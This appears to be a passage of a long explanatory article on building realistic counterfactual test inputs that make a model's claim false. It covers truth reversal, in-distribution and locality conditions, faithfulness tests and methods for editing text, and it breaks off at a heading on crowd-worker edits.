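# Counterfactual test inputs that make a model's claim false while staying realistic

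## What it means to reverse a claim by editing an input

A counterfactual test input is an edited copy of an input that a model has already answered. The tester picks a claim the model made, edits the input so that the claim, or a fact it cites, becomes false, and runs the model again. If the model works from its input, its answer should usually change. Researchers run these tests on language models and on vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Some tests check whether a model uses the evidence it receives, and others check faithfulness, the degree to which a model's stated reasons match what drives its answer.

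In one invented example, a dashboard camera photograph shows a car waiting at a red traffic light, and the model claims "the light is red". In another, a customer writes to a shop that a parcel arrived on 3 March, that the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and that they sent it back on 20 March. The model claims "the return is in time". Both claims are true, the second because the customer had until 2 April.

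A good edit of the photograph turns the light green by darkening the top lamp and lighting the bottom one, and leaves the rest of the junction unchanged. A good edit of the message changes 20 March to 20 April, which is 18 days too late.

Two edits that fail are painting a black square over the traffic light and replacing the return date with a mask symbol, so that the parcel went back on "####". Both are quick to make and remove exactly the evidence the model needed, but neither makes the claim false, because nobody can now tell what colour the light is or whether the customer met the deadline.

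### The notation and the three conditions

Write x for the original input, x′ for the edited input and c for the claim. Let t(c, x) be the truth value of the claim given the input, 1 for true and 0 for false. A claim-reversing edit must give

t(c, x′) = 1 − t(c, x).

An edit that makes a false claim true also reverses it. A claim counts as true here if it is true according to the input. Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, built a fact-checking dataset, VitaminC, that treats truth the same way. One claim in the dataset is that a president honoured Tom Hanks. A model must call it true when given the real evidence and false when given a fictional sentence that contradicts it, whatever the model has memorised about Hanks.

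A good edit must meet three conditions. It must reverse the truth of the claim. The edited input must be in-distribution, meaning that inputs of its kind occur with ordinary frequency in the reference distribution, the population of inputs against which the tester judges realism. The edit must also be local, meaning that it changes what the tester meant to change and nothing else.

Neither the black square nor the mask symbol achieves truth reversal, because both leave t(c, x′) without a value. VitaminC labels this case "not enough information", separately from sentences that support or refute a claim. Schuster and colleagues define the decisive words in a sentence as the smallest set whose removal changes the label to "not enough information". Under this definition, deleting the evidence makes the claim's truth unknown rather than making the claim false.

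Some researchers stipulate that an edited claim is false. In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) replaced the numbers in true claims with # symbols and labelled the results false. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro gave that label only 17% of the time, compared with 90% when a random number replaced the true one. Much of the low score on masked claims is probably due to disagreement about the label, since a statement that unemployment fell to "####" isn't obviously false. A small model that they trained on every kind of altered number, including masks, labelled all the masked claims false. When they left masks out of training, it labelled only 13% of them false, which is roughly what one would expect if "masked means false" is a convention that a model has to learn.

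Both bad edits also break the in-distribution condition, at least if the reference distribution is dashboard footage or a shop's mail. Dashboard footage doesn't contain black squares over traffic lights, and customers don't write "####" for a date. Locality is the only condition that both edits satisfy, and they do so very well.

An edit fails locality if, for example, an image editor turns a traffic light green and also removes a pedestrian from the crossing. The claim "the light is red" is now false and the photograph looks real. But if the model switches from "wait" to "drive on", the tester can't tell whether the green light or the missing pedestrian caused the change.

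Locality in text is a matter of degree. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, point out that nobody can change a fact in a prompt without also changing the wording, so every text edit combines the intended change with some incidental rewording. Even replacing "20 March" with "20 April" changes a word as well as the date.

People were changing one thing and watching the outcome before language models existed. Shukla (2025), in *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals*, introduces the idea with a hiring study in which faculty members saw identical résumés under the names John and Jennifer and tended to favour John. In language processing, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite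 label applied, the text stayed coherent and nothing changed unnecessarily. These requirements are close to the three conditions. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, had experts make similar edits to the test items of ten existing datasets.

### Three kinds of claim

What an edit can show depends on what the claim is about.

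"The light is red" is a claim about the input, so editing the input reverses it directly. In one example from Gardner and colleagues, a sentence states that two similarly coloured, similarly posed chow dogs are face to face in one image. The sentence is true of the original pair of photographs, but replacing one photograph with a similar one makes it false.

They also did the reverse, keeping the photographs and changing "chow dogs" to "cats" in the sentence. Aarnes and Setty have good evidence that editing the claim in this way isn't interchangeable with editing the evidence. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on claims with altered numbers until it correctly rejected about 98% of the claims that had been true before a number was altered. Then they gave it 5,227 pairs from VitaminC in which the claim stays fixed and only a number in the evidence differs. The model got both members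 right in 54% of the pairs, down from 84% before the training. A typical error was to accept "$24.9 million" as support for the claim that a film grossed more than $25 million. The training had apparently taught the model to check whether two numbers are about equal, when the claim required checking which side of a threshold the number falls on. The parcel example has the same structure, because the question is whether the return date falls after 2 April, however close to it.

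Claims about the model's reasons are harder to reverse. Suppose the model answers "the car should wait" and explains "because the light is red". The tester turns the light green. This reverses the cited fact but not the claim about reasons, because that claim is about what drove the answer to the original photograph, which the edit can't change. The tester can still use the edit to check a prediction. If the red light drove the answer, the answer should change once the light is green, provided nothing else in the picture supports waiting. If a pedestrian is still on the crossing, "wait" remains correct, and an unchanged answer is a valid invariance.

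Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, automated this procedure. Their system extracts the visual facts that a vision-language model cites in its explanation, changes them with an image editor, and asks the model the question again. One of their driving scenes nearly matches the traffic-light example, with an edit from "red traffic light" to "green traffic light". They treat a failed test as evidence of a gap between explanation and behaviour, but they take a passed test to mean only that no inconsistency was detected.

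That asymmetry seems right, because a model can pass the test even when its explanation is wrong. For example, a model might ignore the colour of a traffic light and use only the position of the lit lamp, yet give the explanation "because the light is red". An edit that turns the light green also moves the lit lamp from top to bottom, so the model's answer changes as the explanation predicts.

The remaining kind of claim is about what the model would do if the input were edited in a specific way, such as "if the return date had been 20 April, I would have called the return late". It can be tested by making that edit and running the model again. The claim is true if the model then calls the return late and false if it doesn't, regardless of the shop's actual deadline. For example, if a model wrongly applies a 60-day limit, its claim that "20 April would not have changed my answer" could be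 true even though its answer about the return would be wrong.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, had each model classify a text, rewrite it as lightly as possible to change its own classification, and then classify the rewritten version. Across ten open models with between 1 billion and just over 70 billion parameters, the share of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. The second classification is best made in a new context window, as Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) insist in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, because a model that can still see its earlier prediction may be influenced by it.

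### Label flip and prediction flip

The gold label is the correct answer for an input, fixed independently of the model under test. A label flip is a change in the gold label between x and x′, and a prediction flip is a change in the model's answer. Moving the return date to 20 April is a label flip regardless of how the model answers. Moving it to 28 March leaves the gold label unchanged because the return is still in time.

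For a model that answered the original message correctly, there are four possible outcomes:

| | Model's answer changes | Model's answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Gold label changes (20 March to 20 April) | Correct | Error: the model missed the change |
| Gold label stays the same (20 March to 28 March) | Error: the model reacted to a change that doesn't matter | Correct |

Adversarial examples, in the usual sense, are inputs found by searching for a change that alters the model's decision but not the right answer. Gardner and colleagues call this "almost the methodological opposite" of what they do. A claim-reversing edit changes the right answer by construction, and the test is whether the model's decision changes too. Schuster and colleagues trained a classifier on FEVER, an older fact-checking dataset, and ran it on pairs whose gold labels differ. Its prediction flipped on 56%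 of them. With VitaminC examples added to the training data, the figure rose to 86%.

The literature uses one name for both quantities. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) defines the "label flipping rate" as the share of edits that change the model's prediction. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) defines the "label flip rate" as the share of edits that change the ground truth, and notes the difference in a footnote. However, its formula compares the original text's true label with a judge model's prediction for the edited text, so the automatic version uses a second model's prediction in place of the edited text's gold label.

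One version of *iFlip* reaches a label flipping rate of 0.98 on film reviews, meaning that a classifier changed its output on 98% of the rewritten reviews. The rate doesn't measure how many of those reviews a human reader would now call positive instead of negative. The method rewrites a text repeatedly until the classifier's output changes or it runs out of attempts, so some of its successes could well be adversarial examples. Those are no problem for a claim about what the model would do under an edit, because that claim is only about the model's prediction. For a claim about the input, the tester has to establish separately that the correct label changed.

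### In-distribution relative to what?

An input is in-distribution only relative to some population, and the tester has to name that population. Hupkes and colleagues (2022) make a similar demand of generalisation tests in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, where they classify each test by where the shift occurs, for instance between training and test data or between pretraining and test data.

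Realism is traditionally judged against the training data. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) count an input as out-of-distribution if it does not come from the distribution used to train the model, or to fine-tune it if it has been fine-tuned. Their standard example is a mask token that did not appear in training. This definition works well for a small classifier with a known dataset.

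It is hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to current large models. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons for vision-language models. Companies mostly keep the training data private, so outsiders can't check what is in it, and the data is so open-ended that the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar is ill-defined. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) describes the same difficulty for language models and avoids it by using a toy setting. It trains a model from scratch on machine-written short stories that should contain no typos, then inserts some. We can be confident that typos are new to that model, but not to a model trained on web text.

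Realism can also be judged against the task's own dataset or the inputs the model receives in use, and the choice can change whether an edit counts as realistic. A string of # symbols must occur very often in the web text that large language models train on, at least in headings and redactions. The masked date may therefore be ordinary relative to pretraining data but bizarre relative to the messages that customers send to shops. If the question is how the model will handle returns, the shop's customer messages are the relevant population, and the shop can collect and inspect them.

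The same goes for images. After turning the light green, Ding and colleagues made a second edit to their driving scene, replacing a grey car in the intersection with a red bicycle that a person holds upright. A bicycle like this is ordinary in photographs generally, but it is presumably much rarer than another car in footage from a car's front camera. A tester who cares about driving therefore has more reason to worry about the bicycle than about the green light.

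## Why an unfamiliar input gives an unreliable verdict

Unfamiliar inputs are a problem for a tester because training settles how a model behaves only on inputs like the training data. Suppose a model calls the return in time when the customer's message gives 20 March, and late when the date reads "####". It is tempting to conclude that the model relied on the date. The argument against that conclusion goes like this:

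1. Training adjusts a model until it does well on its training data. Many different models do about equally well there, and they can disagree about inputs unlike anything in the data.
2. Replacing the date with "####" removes the date and also creates a message of a kind that the model may never have learned to handle.
3. Either change can alter the answer. The model may have needed the date, or the odd symbols may have pushed it towards "late" for reasons that have nothing to do with dates.
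4. The tester sees only the altered answer, which looks the same in both cases.

Models that are similarly accurate on ordinary inputs can disagree about unfamiliar ones. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test sentences, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on an unfamiliar kind of pair, such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

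Image models show the same pattern. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) trained five copies each of several image models, changing only the order of the training examples. In one of the two configurations that generalised best, four copies did well on three unfamiliar test sets and the fifth did much worse on all of them.

It is less clear how far this applies to current large models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that language models from different training runs agree more about frequent words than about rare ones, which fits the argument. But they also found that larger models come back into agreement faster late in training, so the problem may shrink with scale. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeatedly fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter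 model to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The runs still differed in much that the fine-tuning examples didn't directly demonstrate. For example, two of them scored 56.2 and 35.6 on logic questions, although both reasoned in Greek every time.

An unchanged answer on a strange input is also hard to interpret. The model may call the masked return "in time" because most returns are, even though it would have used a date if the message had contained one. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues note in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models may keep predicting a sentiment after a tester removes every word that expresses one. The model may never have relied on those words, or it may just be guessing because it has to answer.

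### Retraining on the altered inputs

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much unfamiliar inputs can lower a model's accuracy. An image classifier named the right category for 76.68% of clean photographs. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a flat average colour cut its accuracy to 0.5%. New copies of the classifier, trained on photographs altered in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining 10% of the pixels therefore held enough information to identify most of the photographs, so most of the original classifier's drop in accuracy must have occurred because it had never learned to classify such pictures.

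They built a test on this observation and called it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". It evaluates feature-importance methods, which score each pixel or word by how much it mattered to a model's answer. The usual way to check such a method was to remove the features with the highest scores and see how far the model's performance fell. ROAR adds a training run:

1. Use the method to score the pixels of every training and test image.
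2. Replace the highest-scoring share, from 10% up to 90%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images, and compare it with the accuracy after removing random pixels.

Because the new classifier has seen the flat colour throughout its training, a fall in accuracy now indicates missing information. Hooker and colleagues checked this on artificial data with 16 features, of which only four were informative. When they removed the useless features first, accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones. On photographs, three popular importance methods did no better under ROAR than picking pixels at random, though they had seemed to work without retraining.

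ROAR's drawback is that it measures the accuracy of a different model from the one that produced the answers. Hooker and colleagues concede this, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model as well. A tester can conclude much less if accuracy holds up. For example, a driving model might decide whether to wait using only the traffic light. If a tester blanks the lights in all the training images and trains a new model, the new model may learn to use the brake lights of the cars ahead and do just as well. That result would show that street scenes contain redundant evidence, but not what the original model used. *GANMEX* (2020) describes ROAR in general as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset.

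ROAR also scores a method over a whole dataset, so it can't be used to check one claim about one photograph. It also takes a lot of compute. The original study needed five training runs on each of 540 altered datasets.

Several variants followed, and *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes how some of them responded to problems with filling every gap with the same fixed value. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a fault that is harder to repair. When they processed the importance scores in ways that couldn't add information about the model, the ROAR score often improved. They traced this to a bias in favour of blurry masks, which also appeared in ROAD, a later variant. So retraining deals with the problem of unfamiliar inputs, but a better ROAR score doesn't prove that a method describes the model better.

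### The model's prior and its random seed

Hase and colleagues accept that strange inputs are a problem but think that Hooker and colleagues gave the wrong reason. They say that when a tester replaces some features and a single trained model's answer changes, the replacement is unambiguously the cause. For the altered input to be familiar, the model would need different training data, which would make it a different model. This seems correct as far as it goes, since the string "####" did cause the answer "late".

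They argue that importance scores from unfamiliar inputs are "socially misaligned", a term they borrow for explanations that convey different information from what people expect. People expect an importance score to reflect how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. When the altered input is unfamiliar, the score also depends on two things people don't expect it to reflect: the random seed and the model's prior, meaning the tendencies that come from its design and settings instead of its data.

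Their example is a BERT model that learns from a dictionary to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure how important a word was, the tester replaces it with the mask symbol and subtracts:

importance = f(word) − f(mask),

where f is the probability that the model gives to its original answer. Every word turns into the same input, a lone mask, which never occurs in the dictionary. Suppose that two training runs both rate "superb" as positive with probability 0.98, but give the lone mask 0.50 and 0.90 (these figures are invented). The importance of "superb" is then 0.48 in one run and 0.08 in the other, although both models have learned the same thing about the word.

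The tester wants to know how the model handles dates in customers' messages. Its answer to "####" is a poor guide to that, because training left the answer largely to chance. This is true even though the tester usually cares about only one model, whose seed is already fixed, so the answer is a fact about that model.

### Training the model on masked inputs

Another remedy is to include masked inputs in the model's training so that the edit is familiar. Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. It pairs each training text with a copy that has the same label but keeps only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. Unlike ROAR, this produces a single model that does the task and can be tested on one input at a time.

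They first compared five ways of removing words from texts, using BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, each trained with ten different seeds. They removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and treated the loss of accuracy as a sign of how unfamiliar the altered texts were to the model. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask symbol or hid words from the model's attention mechanism. On film reviews, replacing the words' internal vectors with zeros lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than using the mask symbol.

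Generative infill replaces a removed part of an input with plausible content from a generative model. When a language model filled the gaps, the results were regularly more than 10 points worse than with the best method. These figures don't show that infilled text is stranger than masked text, because plausible words can change the correct label, and then a model that labels the new text correctly counts as wrong. The comparison was also uneven, since the researchers took a majority vote over ten random removals per text for the other methods but used only one for infill, to save computation.

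Counterfactual Training raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences in accuracy between ways of removing words. Accuracy on intact texts fell by about 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

The extra training also changed the scores that explanations received. Comprehensiveness, a common score, is the drop in the model's confidence in its original answer when the supposedly important words are removed. On a set of yes/no questions, explanations found by random search scored 55.78 points for ordinary models and 31.62 for models with the extra training. Sufficiency is the drop in confidence when only the important words remain, so lower is better. On sentence pairs, it was −1.54 for ordinary models, meaning they were slightly more confident about the selected fragments than about the full text, and 15.38 for models with the extra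 training.

Hase and colleagues conclude that strange inputs make these scores easy to inflate, because a search can easily find fragments that push an ordinary model's confidence to an extreme. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. A model trained on texts with most of their words missing has also learned to rely on the remaining words, and this alone would shrink the drop in confidence. Hase and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't guarantee the training removes the influence of the seed and the prior.

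Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea by masking anywhere between none and all of the words in half of each training batch. They found no loss of ordinary performance on 16 datasets. They also checked that when every word is masked, a model does at least as well as always naming the most common class. Ordinarily trained models did worse than that, while models trained with masks roughly matched it. Finally, they ran a statistical test on the models' internal activations, which can detect an unfamiliar input but can't prove that an input is familiar. They designed the method for models that learn by filling in masked words, and left extending it to models that predict the next word as future work.

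By 2026 this requirement had entered a definition of faithfulness. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define it for an attribution, a set of scores that assigns a model's output to parts of its input or its internal workings. An attribution is faithful only relative to a chosen family of interventions, such as masking a word, and a tolerance ξ. It must meet two conditions:

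- **Agreement.** The scores predict what the interventions do. If ℓ is the model's score for an output, the predicted change in ℓ must lie within ξ of the observed change.
- **Validity.** The interventions are "training-supported", which means that training included the altered states or explicitly prepared the model for them.

On this definition, masking words can't establish faithfulness for a model that never trained on masks, however well the scores predict the results.

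The same researchers built Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model that learns by restoring masked words, so that the mask comes to mean "no information at this position". Its average benchmark performance is within about 10% of that of open models of similar size that used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power, so it seems possible to make a model testable in this way without a large loss in performance. There is less evidence about how well the resulting tests work. The four interpretability metrics that the researchers track across model sizes all concern the model's internal concepts, and none measures how closely the scores for input words predict the effect of masking a word.

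Masking the date doesn't make the claim false, even if the model handles masks perfectly. Comparing the model's answers with and without the mask shows the effect of knowing the date, but not whether the model would call the return late if the date were 20 April.

### What is open to an outside tester

Both remedies require training the model, so someone who tests a commercial model through its public interface can't use either. A tester with an open model's weights could retrain it, but would then be testing a version that nobody else uses.

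Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". After they mask irrelevant parts of the scan, the classifier switches to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Such errors are systematic, because masking generally pushes predictions towards "healthy". Their correction leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its output scores z to Wz + b, choosing W and b so that the adjusted answers on masked inputs match the model's answers on the intact ones.

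This takes much less compute than retraining, but it still requires the model's score for every possible answer, which a tester who sees only text doesn't have. It also fits the adjustment to the original answer even when the mask covers the tumour, so it may hide some of the changes a tester wants to see.

Removal tests remain common for language models despite these problems. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) lists several as the usual way to assess attributions. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) tested its method on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models by replacing sentences of the prompt, one after another, with the end-of-text token. The method won all 40 comparisons in one set of tests, but the resulting prompts were very unlike anything a user would write. Herrewijnen and colleagues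 consider such tests unreliable for large language models, partly because unnatural text can cause a model to refuse. More generally, a model may treat a recognisably artificial input differently from an ordinary one.

An outside tester can choose an edit that the model's training already covers. Changing 20 March to 20 April needs no retraining, because any large language model has seen many dated messages. If "training-supported" extends to new inputs of a familiar kind, such an edit meets the validity condition without the developer's help. For the same reason, changing a light in an image to green is better than blanking or blurring it.

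Realistic edits don't remove every source of doubt. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that deleting a comma can change a language model's answer, so a tester still has to find out how often harmless rewording changes it. An edit can also combine familiar parts in an unfamiliar way, such as a green light above a queue of stationary cars. Researchers disagree about whether tests should break correlations like the one between green lights and moving cars.

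### Strange inputs also occur in use

One objection is that models receive strange inputs in real use, such as images from a muddy camera lens or customers' scans with a date blacked out. Users will want to know if a model behaves badly on such inputs, and a test that uses only tidy inputs won't show this.

Testing models on strange inputs is useful, but it measures something different from testing them on realistic ones. Covering the traffic light with a black square shows what the model does when the light is hidden, and the right response is presumably to slow down. Turning the light green shows whether the model uses the colour when the light is visible. A model could pass either test and fail the other.

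Research on realistic tests sometimes explicitly separates them from tests that are meant to be strange. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) leaves out a group of test instructions that ask for prompts "as weird and OOD as you can", where OOD means out-of-distribution. Those instructions are meant to find unexpected behaviour, so their quality can't be judged by realism.

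In-distribution inputs can also be messy. *RealityTest* (2026) collected questions that people use to find out whether they are talking to an AI. The phrasing of the question explained more of the variation in whether models disclosed that they were AIs than the choice of model did, so a benchmark with a narrow set of questions would be a poor guide to behaviour in use. If muddy lenses are common in dashboard footage, muddy photographs belong in the reference distribution, and the tester should include some among the originals. The edit then changes a red light behind mud to a green light behind the same mud.

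## Ways of editing text, and which of them work

Anyone who knows the shop's deadline can change 20 March to 20 April by hand. But a test usually needs hundreds of edits, and most claims depend on more than one date, so researchers have tried many ways of producing edits, from deleting a word to asking a large language model for a rewrite.

### Deleting, negating and swapping

Deletion removes chosen words from a text. Deleting the return date, like masking it, leaves the claim's truth unknown. Deletion reverses a claim only in special cases, such as removing "not" from "I did not miss the deadline".

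Deleting one word seems to make an input only slightly less realistic. In *Double Trouble*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2021) deleted single words from the inputs of BERT classifiers on three datasets, and accuracy fell by only 1 to 5 points. It fell by 16 to 26 points when they deleted about half the words.

Adding "not" to reverse a claim works better for facts with two possible values, such as whether the customer kept the receipt, than for facts with many, such as a date. "I did not send it back on 20 March" doesn't make the return late, because it doesn't give the actual date, which could be 19 March.

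Even then, the word "not" can reveal the answer. SNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The crowd workers who wrote it often used negation to produce contradictions, so a model can do well by answering "contradiction" whenever it sees a negative word. A tester who reverses every claim with "not" can't tell whether a model read the sentences or used this shortcut.

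A swap by rule replaces a name, number or date with another of the same type. With a randomly chosen date, the return is often still on time, so the rule has to include the deadline, 2 April, and choose a later date. A big advantage is that the gold label then follows by arithmetic. Gardner and colleagues warn that such rules are hard to write for most tasks, because a program that reliably changes the right answer usually has to be able to do the task already.

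Swaps also tend to contradict the rest of the text. Suppose the customer had added "that's only 17 days after it arrived". Changing the date to 20 April would make the message inconsistent, and a model that still classifies the return as in time may be relying on the 17 days.

### Refilling a gap with a masked language model

A masked language model such as BERT predicts hidden words from the words on both sides. To edit a text, the tester hides part of it and the model fills the gap. The result usually reads well, but the most plausible word is often the one the tester removed. Pham and colleagues found that BERT's top prediction was the original word about 49%, 60% and 65% of the time on their three datasets.

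They were studying an importance score called input marginalization, which averages a classifier's output over BERT's guesses:

importance = L(f(x)) − L(Σ p(w) · f(x with w in the gap)).

Here f is the classifier's probability for its answer, p(w) is the probability that BERT gives the word w, and L converts a probability to log-odds. If BERT is almost certain of the original word, the average is almost equal to f(x), so the word's importance is close to zero however much the classifier relies on that word. In a sentence about people preparing hot air balloons, BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997, and the word's importance stayed near zero even when the researchers randomised the classifier's final layer.

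Pham and colleagues found no evidence that using BERT to replace each word worked better than deleting it. An earlier study had found that it did, but its evaluation also used BERT to replace words. When Pham and colleagues evaluated by deletion instead, deletion did best. This is a reason to be wary of any comparison that uses the same tool to make the edits and to evaluate them.

Infill helped somewhat when many words were missing. Pham and colleagues added it to LIME, an explanation method that removes about half the words at a time. LIME then scored slightly but consistently better on tests that retrain the classifier, though its explanations did not agree any better with the words people marked as important.

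Claim-reversing edits have a problem similar to that of importance scores. Suppose a message says that a parcel arrived on 3 March and was returned on the 20th of a month hidden from the model. "March" is an obvious guess. A tester can forbid the original word, but the model will still choose words that fit the rest of the message. "21 March" and "20 April" fit equally well, so a plausible edit may not make the claim false.

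### Training a model to make edits

One remedy is to tell the infill model which answer to aim for. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, do this in two stages:

1. **Training the editor.** They hide the words that most influence the classifier, as measured by its gradients, and train T5, a text-generating model, to restore them when given the remaining text and the label.
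2. **Searching for an edit.** They give the editor the opposite label and hide different shares of the words, up to 55%. The editor proposes 15 versions for each share. The search keeps the three most promising texts, repeats for up to three rounds, and stops when the classifier's prediction flips.

MiCE flipped the prediction for every film review and for 92% to 95% of a set of multiple-choice reading questions. It changed 17% to 33% of the words on average. The edited texts were about as predictable to a language model as the originals, but that model was T5, which also wrote the edits, so the score may favour them.

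In one review that praises a film's acting, characters and comic moments, MiCE changed only the rating, from 7/10 to 4/10. The classifier switched to "negative", although Ross and colleagues describe the text as still overwhelmingly positive. The edit reveals something valuable about the classifier, which seems to give the rating more weight than the rest of the review, but it doesn't clearly change the correct label. On the parcel message, MiCE would look for any small change that makes the model answer "late". That might be a new date, or an apology that the model associates with late returns.

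Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with human edits on 76 reviews. The edits were similar in size, but MiCE changed only about 30% of the words that people had changed. This low overlap is reasonable for a method that explains a classifier, but it is a good reason not to treat MiCE's edits as human ones. MiCE also needs the classifier's gradients, so it can't search for edits that change a commercial model's output when the model is available only through an API.

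In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) separated making edits from choosing them. They trained GPT-2, an early text generator, on about 186,000 pairs of similar sentences. A user supplies a sentence and can add a code for the type of change, such as negation, a new quantity or a deletion. The user can also mark where the change should go. The codes raised the share of edits of the requested type by up to 42%.

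Polyjuice doesn't aim for a particular label. From "It is great for kids" it can produce "It is great for adults", which is still positive, or "It is great for no one", which isn't. To build test sets, Wu and colleagues asked crowd workers to label each new sentence, then discarded the 40% to 63%, depending on the task, whose label had not changed. For the parcel, Polyjuice might offer "21 March", "20 April" and "a Tuesday", and a person would have to pick the one that makes the return late.

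The researchers estimate that labelling took about 70% less effort than writing. Crowd workers thought native speakers had likely written 76% to 86% of the edited sentences, so a noticeable minority still read oddly. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports that some of Polyjuice's output contained leftover placeholder words, which had to be removed.

### Retrieving real text, then rewriting

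Generators tend to repeat a few kinds of edit. *CORE* (Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues, 2022) tries to add variety by borrowing phrases from real text. It uses human edits to train a search model that finds sentences on a similar subject with the opposite label. For film reviews, the model searches about 8 million sentences. GPT-3, a large language model, then receives the original review, keywords from the retrieved sentences and four examples of good edits, and writes a lightly edited review.

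The examples show what the retrieved words can add. One negative review ends by telling readers not to watch the film unless they like "such a low class torture". GPT-3 without retrieval changed this to "watch it unless you don't like such a high class torture", which does not read as praise. With retrieval, it wrote "definitely watch it if you like such a high class production". In another example, the edit had to make the sentence "My taxes are $135" false. GPT-3 alone added "not", while CORE produced "My taxes are probably over $135".

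Dixit and colleagues mostly evaluated CORE by training classifiers on its edits. On one set of reviews edited by experts, this raised accuracy from 81.4% to 84.6%. Edits from GPT-3 alone gave 83.4%, so most of the improvement came from GPT-3, and human edits gave 86.7%. The researchers call the automatic edits noisy, so a tester would still have to check each label.

CORE's typical risk is poor locality, because the text it retrieves can bring in unrelated details. For the parcel message, it might retrieve another customer's "we finally posted it at the end of April after two complaints". The date reverses the claim, but the mention of complaints could also affect the model's output.

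### Prompting a large model

The simplest method now is to tell a large language model what edit to make. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (McAleese and Keane, 2024) compared five methods on a BERT classifier. Language models wrote the most natural edits but often failed to change the classifier's output. Older methods that use the classifier's internals to substitute words changed the output more often.

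McAleese and Keane count an edit as failed if the classifier's output doesn't change, which makes sense if the goal is to explain the classifier. But a tester can't tell from a low flip rate whether the language model wrote bad edits or the classifier misread good ones.

Later methods add feedback. FitCF (2025) gives a language model the words that mattered most to the classifier, then keeps the edits that flip the classifier's prediction and uses them as examples in a second prompt. iFlip, the rewriting loop from Wang and colleagues, can return each failed edit to the language model with the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, or the language model's own written critique.

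The loop raises the flip rate a lot. On news articles, where the edit has to change the apparent topic, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters flipped a BERT classifier 42% of the time with a single plain prompt and 98% with all the feedback combined. But similarity to the original fell from 0.71 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 means an identical meaning. Editing the first sentence of SNLI pairs remained harder, and the best version of iFlip flipped the prediction for only 59% to 66% of pairs, depending on the language model.

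The content of the feedback may not matter much. In one comparison on SNLI, retrying without feedback flipped 51% of predictions, and naming the words that influenced the classifier raised this to between 56% and 62%. Naming random words raised it to 67%. Perhaps naming any words at all makes the language model try something new.

Wang and colleagues also trained classifiers on the edits of a 7-billion-parameter model, which gives some indirect evidence about gold labels. On film reviews, these edits were nearly as good as human ones. The best classifiers reached about 91% accuracy on reviews that people had edited, up from 50% without any edited training data. On SNLI pairs with an edited first sentence, human edits raised accuracy from 33% to 51%, but iFlip's edits didn't raise it. I would expect this if many of iFlip's edits lacked their intended labels, although other faults could have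 the same effect.

The three language models in this study have between 7 and 70 billion parameters, and the best models of 2026 are much stronger. Kalyvas and colleagues found that larger models were better at editing texts to change their own answers, which suggests that larger models will make better edits here too. For a case as simple as the parcel, a good prompt would state the deadline, ask for a return date that misses it, and ask the model to adjust any other wording that depends on the date. The prompt should not mention the tested model's answer, because an editor that keeps trying until that answer changes selects edits that exploit the tested model's weaknesses.

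### Edits by crowd workers

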